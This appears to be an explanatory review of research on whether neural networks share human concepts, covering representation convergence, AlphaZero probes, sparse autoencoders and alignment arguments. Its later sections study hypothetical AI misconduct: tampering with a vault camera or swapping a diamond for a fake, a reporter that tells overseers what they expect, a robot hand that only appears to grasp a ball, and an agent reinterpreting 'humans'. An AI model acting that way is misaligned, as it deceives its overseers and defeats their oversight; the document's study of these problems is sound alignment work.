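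You, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* whether convergence extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, they joined all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible links, then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also rose with capability. However, such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so the test is not independent of the neighbour comparison, and the two measures ranked pairs of networks almost identically.

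You and colleagues also gave a shared neighbour less weight if the two networks placed it at different distances. The score kept 86% of its value under a mild penalty, 39% under a stronger one, and 6% under a still stricter one. This is about what one would expect if the distances differed by 16% on average. Whether that is a large disagreement depends on how much the distances vary. As the penalty grew stricter, stronger networks were no longer clearly more similar than weaker ones.

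Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models by how their representations affect their output. For each word, they found the change in a layer's numbers that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how the models arrange the changes for 1,456 words, using a version of centred kernel alignment that corrects for width. Similarity between models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers. It rose with model size up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and then levelled off.

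The arrangements are similar enough that Murphy and Brostow could fit one rotation on some words and use it to map other words from one network to another. They added the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model trained only on text to the image-processing part of another network as it processed a photograph of a dog. That network then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers trained without text. But those classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named, so they shared a set of human distinctions with the language model.

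### Scientific models of matter

Networks trained on atoms are a better test of convergence than networks trained on photographs and text, because photographs and text come from people. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many learned from quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The smaller these models' errors were, the more similar their representations were to those of the best model.

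Models given the positions of a molecule's atoms also had representations similar to those of models given only a line of text that encodes how the atoms are joined. Their similarity was higher than the highest reported for image and language networks. General language models given the line of text were about as similar to the models given atomic positions as specialized chemistry models were. Edamadaka and colleagues also estimated how many independent numbers each representation uses. Across models of many designs, the estimate was about five for small molecules and about ten for a varied set of materials. This supports Wentworth's claim that most physical systems have compact summaries, but it does not show whether the five numbers match any quantities that chemists use.

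Shared data explains part of the convergence even here. On familiar materials, two models of different designs trained on the same dataset were more alike than two models of the same design trained on different datasets. On large molecules unlike any in their training data, nearly all the models made bigger errors, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks key chemical information. Networks can agree because they all miss the same things, so agreement alone does not show that they have found the structure of the world.

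### Networks and human vision

Vision is the best place to test the falling part of Olah's curve, because some networks now recognize objects better than people do. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of an image that people use to recognize an object with the parts that most affect a network's decision. Across 84 networks, the more accurate ones tended to rely on parts less similar to those people use.

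Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, collected results on how well networks predict neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that monkeys and people use to recognize objects. Predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and got worse in more accurate networks. At the peak, networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The same rise and fall appeared in a second set of recordings and in the comparison of image regions. On a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels, 111 of the networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

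This has the shape of Olah's curve, but networks past the peak probably do not use better concepts than ours. Many rely on watermarks and backgrounds, which help identify objects in internet photographs but would be much less useful elsewhere. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to attend to the same image regions as people, which made the networks more human-like and more accurate. If accuracy required concepts unlike ours, that training should have made them less accurate.

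Similarity does not fall on other measures. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that similarity to neurons levels off as networks and their training data grow, while similarity to people's behaviour keeps rising. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested how well 86 representations predict people's choices as they learn new categories and values, and found that larger networks did better. Networks that did well on these tasks tended to do badly on the comparison of image regions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that how well networks matched people's similarity judgements depended heavily on the training data and training goal, but hardly at all on size.

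Thus a network can make the same choices as people while attending to different parts of the picture. Choices matter more than attention to the question of whether human concepts survive, because two observers can share a concept and detect it by different signs. For example, one birdwatcher may recognize a robin by its song and another by its breast, but both have the concept of a robin.

### Restoring broad human categories

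Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, examined which human categories image networks lack. They asked people to pick the odd one out from sets of very different things, from sets within one category that required fine distinctions, and from sets where one item belonged to another category. They then retrained several networks to imitate human judgements. The table shows how often a network chose the same picture as most people, and how well people agreed with one another.

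| Judgement | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the networks were worst at broad comparisons, and one classifier was barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Saxe's simple network learned broad contrasts first, but it had to predict every property of each item, whereas a classifier trained to name 1,000 kinds of object isn't rewarded for grouping lizards and fish together as animals.

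The broad categories were still partly present, however. To produce the human-like judgements for retraining, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues applied one simple transformation to an existing image network's representations, stretching some directions and shrinking others. On new questions about the picture set used to fit the transformation, the adjusted network matched people 61.7% of the time, close to the maximum possible 67%. In 2022 Muttenthaler and another group of colleagues had found that a transformation learned from one set of human judgements also improved the match on two others. So a simple calculation could recover much of the human arrangement from many of these networks, even though the networks' own measure of similarity did not reflect it.

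The retrained networks also did better at some practical tasks, improving in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn each category from a single example. They came to resemble one another more closely too, so in this case convergence with people brought convergence between networks. But convergence between networks need not bring convergence with people, since the matter models converged without any human judgements to imitate.

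### Whether networks find our theories

We cannot tell from similar arrangements of pictures whether a network has found a theory, such as Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of distance. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this directly in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on many simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force in other cases. A network that already used force to predict motion should have needed only a few examples.

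The network predicted the forces badly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a complicated expression with no physical meaning, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a method that had access to the true masses and positions. Predicting orbits accurately does not require the concept of force. Kepler, for example, described planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Because force is mass times acceleration, anyone who knows a planet's mass can still calculate the force on it from the network's predicted positions, just as temperature can be calculated from simulated atoms. But there is no sign that the network represented force.

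This network had seen only orbits, and a concept such as force is most useful to an observer that must also predict pendulums, springs and falling stones. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), Fu, Liu and Tegmark trained many networks from different random starting points on standard mechanics problems, varied the number of physical systems, and compared the theories the networks learned. With few systems, many theories fitted the data. As the number of systems grew, the networks tended to agree, though they sometimes split into groups with different theories, and the starting point still had a strong effect.

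The networks also switched from something close to a Hamiltonian on simple problems to a Lagrangian on more complex ones. The Hamiltonian in these cases is the total energy, kinetic plus potential, while the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Physicists use both and can calculate each from the other. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian is L = ½mv² − ½kx², where v is the weight's speed and x is the stretch of the spring. Multiplying v by the rate at which L changes with v gives mv², and subtracting L leaves ½mv² + ½kx², the total energy. Two of these networks could therefore treat different quantities as fundamental and still be able to recover each other's concepts.

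But Fu, Liu and Tegmark had built part of human physics into their networks. Each network had to produce a single quantity and derive the motion from how that quantity changes, which is how the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian work. Vafa's network had no such constraint and found neither the Hamiltonian nor the Lagrangian. These experiments suggest that broader training narrows the range of theories a network can learn, but not that a network free to choose any form of theory would arrive at ours.

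## Searching for human concepts inside systems that outperform people

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network had learned the concept of force by having it predict forces. Researchers can also look for a concept directly in a network's internal activity. Networks that outperform people are the most interesting to search because they may have replaced the concepts that people use. Chess suits this work well because players have named its concepts for centuries, programmers have turned many of them into formulas, and some of the strongest programs learned the game without seeing a person play.

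### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. To test whether a chess network represents that a player is in check, researchers run it on thousands of positions, record the numbers z that one layer computes, and label each position as check or not. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b predicts the label as well as possible, and test the result on positions they have held back. If the concept has a numerical value, they usually report r², the share of the value's variation that the probe predicts. An r² of 1 is perfect, and an r² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

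A network computes its activity from the position, so the activity cannot contain more information about the position than the board does. But the network can rearrange that information so that a simple calculation can extract the concept. Researchers measure this by comparing a probe of the trained network's activity with probes of the board itself and of an untrained network.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

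Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and predicts who will win, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied the network without the search. They saved copies of it during a million training steps and probed each of its 20 layers for human concepts. Some concepts came from the formulas of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116.

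The probes predicted many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps. From then on, their accuracy rose quickly across roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. In an earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that a probe of the trained network predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. The researchers also used the number of each kind of piece on the two sides to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. By about 128,000 steps, the weights in this calculation were close to the values players commonly give the pieces, such as nine pawns for a queen.

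Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, examined games between copies of AlphaZero from successive points in training before he saw any of these results. In his view, the copy from 16,000 training steps had only a crude sense of what pieces are worth, while the copy from 32,000 steps had a solid one. He thought later copies differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king. The researchers also used broader concepts, instead of piece counts, to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Here too, the value of pieces mattered first and king safety only later.

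AlphaZero did not follow the history of human play, however. Nearly all recorded games before 1800 begin with the same move, and players only gradually adopted others. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Separate training runs also settled on different openings. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, players regard two replies for Black as equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and two others gave the alternative at least 89%. Yet when McGrath and colleagues probed a second run for human concepts, the concepts developed in much the same way as in the first, so in this case networks that chose different moves still had similar concepts.

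### Concepts that become harder to read

Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to read from AlphaZero's activity, but it became harder to read as AlphaZero grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's measure of material (the value of each side's pieces) also became harder to read from the later layers. Simpler facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, remained easy to read.

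McGrath and colleagues suggest that early layers may compute such concepts for later layers to use, after which the network discards them or encodes them in a more complicated form. AlphaZero may also weigh threats differently from Stockfish. The probe's largest errors suggest that some mismatches are disagreements, not noise. In the twelve positions where the probe's rating of White's chances most exceeded Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture in the middle of an exchange, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

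A low probe score may not mean that the network lacks the concept. McGrath and colleagues could not detect some pawn concepts at any stage of training, but they had limited how many of the layer's values each probe could use, and information about pawns may be spread over many squares. A high score does not prove that the network uses the concept either, since the probe may be detecting something that tends to accompany it.

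Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed its layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached 85% in early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers, where chance is about 50%. They concluded that networks develop increasingly alien representations as they optimize for performance. But they compared layers within one trained network, not networks of different strengths. The late layers produce the move, and may no longer need concepts that earlier layers have already used.

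Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. Accuracy in recognizing knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, fell from 84% to 72%. The researchers took this as a sign that the network had memorized patterns instead of learning the concepts. The drop could also come from the probes, which they had trained only on ordinary chess, with at most 1,500 positions.

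### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers looked for weights v that made the weighted sum v·z at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the matching step of the worse ones, favouring solutions with few large weights. Such a v represents something that the preferred line increases. For lines that work by preventing something, they reversed the condition.

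They then kept only concepts that an earlier copy of AlphaZero could learn. This copy agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find out whether a concept was new to people, they checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on grandmasters' games. This check removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

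Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved a set of puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
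|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but the variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore probably real, though its size is quite uncertain.

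It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the earlier copy of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They gave no grandmaster a lesson on random positions, so the experiment cannot distinguish learning a particular concept from learning AlphaZero's style in general.

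In one puzzle illustrating a new concept, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster's score on the puzzles for this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

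Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining these ideas in this kind of position was new. The grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas for the same concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people are quicker to assume which concepts matter in a given position, while AlphaZero is more flexible. If so, the grandmasters refined their understanding of chess without giving anything up. But the method could find only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so it gives no information about those too difficult to teach.

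### Splitting activity into features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search a network for concepts without listing them in advance. The autoencoder has a dictionary of features, each a fixed pattern of activity, and approximates the network's activity as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes both errors in the approximation and the use of many features at once. Researchers then interpret each feature by examining the inputs that activate it. They turned to this method because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

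Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied how the features change as the dictionary grows. They trained dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features on the activity of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is far less capable than people. Because the network stayed the same, the experiment resembles successive refinement, in which an observer describes the same data with more and more storage.

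Some features split into finer ones. Earlier researchers had found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it became three features, for letters, for digits and for a particular kind of encoded text. Other features were new. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in a smaller one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure". Leask and colleagues found that adding new features like this to the smaller dictionary usually improved its approximations. Adding a feature that resembled an existing one usually made them worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice.

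Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with just one. The larger dictionary has no feature for blue. In the terms used for the simulated gas, blue is no longer represented, but it is still recoverable by checking whether the feature for blue squares, blue circles or blue triangles is active.

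Leask and colleagues found such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder to break down the 49,152 features learned by the first. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. To check their descriptions of the parts, they gave another language model the parts of one feature and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features.

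They concluded that no single size of dictionary yields a complete set of basic concepts, and that researchers should choose whatever size suits their task. This weakens any argument that a network lacks a human concept because a sparse autoencoder did not find it. A dictionary of another size might include it. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), informal notes from the AI company's research team, introduced a new version.

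Biologists can compare such features with categories they established by experiment. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in natural protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with up to 143 known biological categories, including the sites where other molecules attach. Individual neurons matched far fewer categories. Other features responded consistently to patterns that the databases do not label, and some features helped to identify labels missing from a database. An unlabelled feature could therefore reflect a gap in the records, a pattern that biologists have not studied or an accident of the method, and only further work on the proteins can show which.

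### Finding any algorithm in any network

A more rigorous test, known as causal abstraction, is to intervene on the network. Suppose researchers think a network completes sentences about two people using an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. Given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the network should answer "Juana". The researchers run the network on two sentences with different name orders, copy the activity that supposedly encodes the order from one run to the other, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. If it reliably does, they conclude that the network carries out the algorithm.

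To find the part to copy, researchers need a map that rearranges a layer's activity so that each variable in the algorithm has its own place. Most use linear maps, which combine activations only by weighted sums. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible answer, some pattern of activity in each layer would produce it. The proof also assumes that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps and that the possible inputs are countable, though there may be infinitely many.

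If every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in a network, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the pattern, calculate what the algorithm would have done with it, and relabel the pattern to match. The map then does the calculation that researchers attribute to the network. Newman's objection to structural realism was similar, since someone free to choose any relation can find a given structure almost anywhere.

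Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tried to match the algorithm for the two names to language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. A flexible map matched it perfectly to models of every size before training. It also found a match in small trained models that could not do the task. The theorem assumes that the network performs the task, so these results show that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and its match improved roughly in step with that model's ability to do the task.

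Researchers can answer the objection by restricting the map. They can require it to be linear, or penalize its complexity, for example by adding the length of its description to the length of its errors. They can also check how well it works on an untrained network or with random labels. McGrath and colleagues did much of this. Their probes were linear and used few activations, and the probes scored zero when random values replaced the real concepts. The objection therefore largely doesn't apply to their evidence that AlphaZero acquired human concepts.

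The restrictions have a drawback, because networks may encode some concepts in other ways. In GPT-2, for example, features for the days of the week form a circle, which no single weighted sum can capture, so a linear probe might miss the concept even if the network relies on it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be allowed to be. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

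Calling a concept "recoverable" from a network means little without a limit on the computation used to recover it, as in Wentworth's example of encryption. Even an untrained network preserves all the information in its inputs if it keeps them distinct. Training makes some concepts much easier to recover than others.

### Putting machine concepts into words

Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a network's concept in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, and that a concept people lack may need a new term. They avoided the problem by teaching the concepts with examples. Kuhn thought historians could learn an old scientific vocabulary in much the same way, without translating it.

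In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words that people and machines can share. A good new word would be precise but general enough to use in many contexts. The researchers taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so this demonstration shows that people can teach a machine a new word, but not that people can learn a new concept from a machine.

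Another approach is to translate a network's activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic trained its language model Claude to do this with its own activity, using a method called natural language autoencoders. The objection to flexible maps applies here too, because the translator is itself a powerful network and its fluent text might come more from the translator than from the activity. Even a faithful translator would have to describe an unfamiliar concept with familiar words.

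Anthropic says that its techniques for describing a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. These techniques could help with that without teaching people any new concepts, because people already have words for both.

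## Arguments about giving an AI goals stated in human concepts

People write an AI's goals in human concepts, but the system may come to predict the world with different ones. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its model of the world may no longer include atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines how good any given state is.

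Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent uses to predict them. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, not the readings, and because the agent might manipulate the sensor.

### Mapping new states to old ones

De Blanc's method carries an agent's utility function, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is, from an old model to a new one. A program maps each new state to old states, with a probability for each. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The program also maps old states to new ones, and adjusts both mappings until each model can be used in place of the other. Translating a new state into old terms, predicting the result of an action with the old model and translating that result back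 should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best mapping from ten runs of the program, and how that mapping would also carry over a different goal, standing in the second of the original four cells.

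| New cell | Matching old cells | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Translating an old cell into the new model and back always returns the same cell for the two end cells, and does so about 85% of the time for the two middle cells, so the old concepts are nearly recoverable. De Blanc expected this to be typical, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other. His method therefore assumes that the new model at least roughly refines the old one.

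The method works badly when the new model contains something unlike anything in the old one. Suppose the agent discovers a shaft in the floor that would wreck it. The method must still treat the shaft as a mixture of the four old cells, and an average of old utilities can't be lower than the lowest of them. The shaft therefore gets a utility of at least 0, no worse than an ordinary cell in the middle of the corridor.

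The method also gives a bad result if someone puts a picture of the right end in front of the agent's sensor while the agent is somewhere else. In the old model, the sensor shows the right end only when the agent is there, so this reading has zero probability anywhere else, which the method counts as an infinite error. To avoid that error, the mapping has to treat the new state as partly "at the right end". The agent therefore gets some credit for being at the right end when it is only seeing a picture of it.

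De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. The method applies only to models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

### Ontology identification

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed a version of the problem that leaves out most other difficulties. *Diamond maximizer* asks how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. Diamond seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. Programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so may not know what a carbon atom really is. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model of the world.

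Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make diamonds, and the agent can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, it cannot redefine carbon as atoms with six protons, as chemists did. Its best remaining explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its camera. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe it believes surrounds the computer and ignore the diamonds we know.

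In this example, nuclear physics refines the old concept, since anyone who knows the number of protons in each nucleus can pick out the carbon atoms. The agent fails because it has no rule for restating its goal in terms of the refined concept. An agent might need such a rule long before it discovers new physics, because it could find a more efficient way to do calculations about diamonds.

Refinement can also raise questions that the old concept does not settle. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so somebody must decide whether it counts as carbon. Whether a chimpanzee is a person is a similar question, because people formed the concept of a person from clear cases, and a chimpanzee's mind has only some of the parts of a human one. An agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but only if it can still identify the programmers. If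 its instructions describe them as things made of atoms and its model contains only quantum fields, it must first work out which parts of its model correspond to them.

### Model splintering

The researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when a finer model replaces a coarse one, so that each old situation corresponds to many new ones and features that used to be clear no longer fit. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he places such changes on a continuum from small shifts in the agent's surroundings to a complete change of ontology.

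For example, researchers have proposed limiting an AI's power by penalizing changes in how well it could achieve various goals. This measure matches what people mean by power in typical situations, but not in all of them. The two might differ if the AI kept its own abilities constant but built a powerful assistant. The concept of power can therefore be extended to unfamiliar cases in several ways that all agree on the familiar ones. Armstrong says that there is sometimes one clear way to extrapolate a concept and sometimes several.

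A concept can splinter without being replaced. It can remain exactly recoverable in its old domain, but the people who set the goal never decided what the concept should mean outside that domain. If Armstrong is right, alignment would be difficult even if every gain in capability only refined existing concepts.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a case in which an AI already has the information people want. The AI guards a diamond in a vault full of equipment that people do not know how to operate. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly in those cases,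 the predictor must somehow take these changes into account. The researchers want to train a reporter that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on these. A direct translator computes the answer from the predictor's variables. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people sometimes give wrong answers during training, the training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

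Christiano and colleagues expect that each human concept can be computed from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while a person distinguishes only "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". A short calculation would convert the predictor's description into the person's, but it is difficult to make training find that calculation.

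Favouring simple reporters may stop working as the predictor's model gets finer. It seems a natural solution because a human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while a direct translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the questions. But those definitions may get longer with a finer model. To count the people in a room, a translator needs a short calculation if the predictor represents solid bodies, a longer one if it represents molecules and a longer one still if it represents fields. The human simulator stays the same size, so it could eventually become simpler than the translator. Refinement can therefore leave a concept recoverable but make the right reporter harder to train.

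The researchers also looked for ways each of their other remedies could fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's activity as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video.

In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the best predictor has discarded the familiar concepts. They think the mismatch is unlikely to be as clean as the one between solid objects and atoms. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which people would not recognize the predictor's variables as abstractions at all. Even then, they hope that people could recognize the correct correspondence between those variables and their own concepts once they had it, just as someone given the program behind a simulated universe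 could watch it run and work out which parts were people. This still requires the old concepts to be recoverable from the predictor's variables, even if the predictor does not represent them.

### When one belief model can stand in for another

People who train an AI by rating its behaviour can also be wrong about what it did. In one experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that appeared to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what evaluators believe. If we know that they thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from their approval that they value grasping.

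In one theory, each behaviour has features, such as security flaws in a piece of code, each present to some degree. A person assigns a value to each feature and rates a behaviour by adding up the values of the features they believe it has, weighted by degree. Suppose a reviewer cares about security flaws but has not noticed any in the code samples they rated. Their ratings don't determine the value they place on flaws, so a system that infers the reviewer's goals from those ratings might assign flaws a positive value. Adding a rated sample in which the reviewer notices a flaw fixes the problem, even if they still overlook the flaw in an earlier sample.

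Nobody has a list of the features a person actually uses, so Lang and Forré ask when another list could replace it. They define one belief model as covering another if, for any values the person might hold, it can reproduce both the true worth of every behaviour and every rating the person would give. They prove that this is possible exactly when a suitable linear map, which they call a morphism, connects the two models. Such a map exists if fixed weighted sums of the new features give the degree to which each behaviour has each human feature, and the same sums translate the new model's account of the person's beliefs into what the person actually believes.

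A network with separate features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles could meet the first of these conditions for the concept of blue by adding the three features together. Features for weight and volume would not be enough for density, as with Saxe's simple network, so the condition is stricter than recoverability.

A model that covers the person's own may also leave more possible goals consistent with the person's ratings. If a person has rated only blue squares, a system that uses the person's single concept of blue can infer the value of a blue triangle, but a system with separate features for blue squares and blue triangles cannot. An assumption about which distinctions matter can make up for this. In Lang and Forré's example, a person rates scenes of a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid and does not care about a scene's orientation. A model that distinguishes orientations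 recovers the person's goal if it assumes that rotating or reflecting a scene does not change its value, but not if it puts no constraint on the values.

One preliminary proposal is to build covering models from large pretrained networks, because sparse autoencoders already use linear maps to extract concepts that people can interpret. The proposal comes from theoretical work.

### The disagreement between Wentworth and Yudkowsky

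In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2022 Yudkowsky had described an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If so, Wentworth argued, no instruction in human concepts would reliably keep its meaning inside a powerful system. A system with the goal of keeping humans around might replace us with something that fitted its own concept of "humans" and used fewer resources. He would then consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. If the hypothesis mostly holds, most human concepts have fairly short and faithful translations into a strong system's concepts, and many approaches to alignment could work. He gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10% to 20%.

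Wentworth's argument requires that human concepts be recoverable from the AI's concepts through a reasonably short translation. A very long translation would be nearly as bad as none, because engineers would have to specify it very precisely to give the system the intended goal.

In a reply under Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky took a more qualified position than in 2022. He expected an AI's concepts to resemble ours where they serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find that it had thoughts about electrons. He expected less resemblance in concepts about possible actions, and least in what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the observer's own workings. For example, "easy to understand" depends on what takes a person effort, and an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He considered both human values and corrigibility (roughly,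 an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

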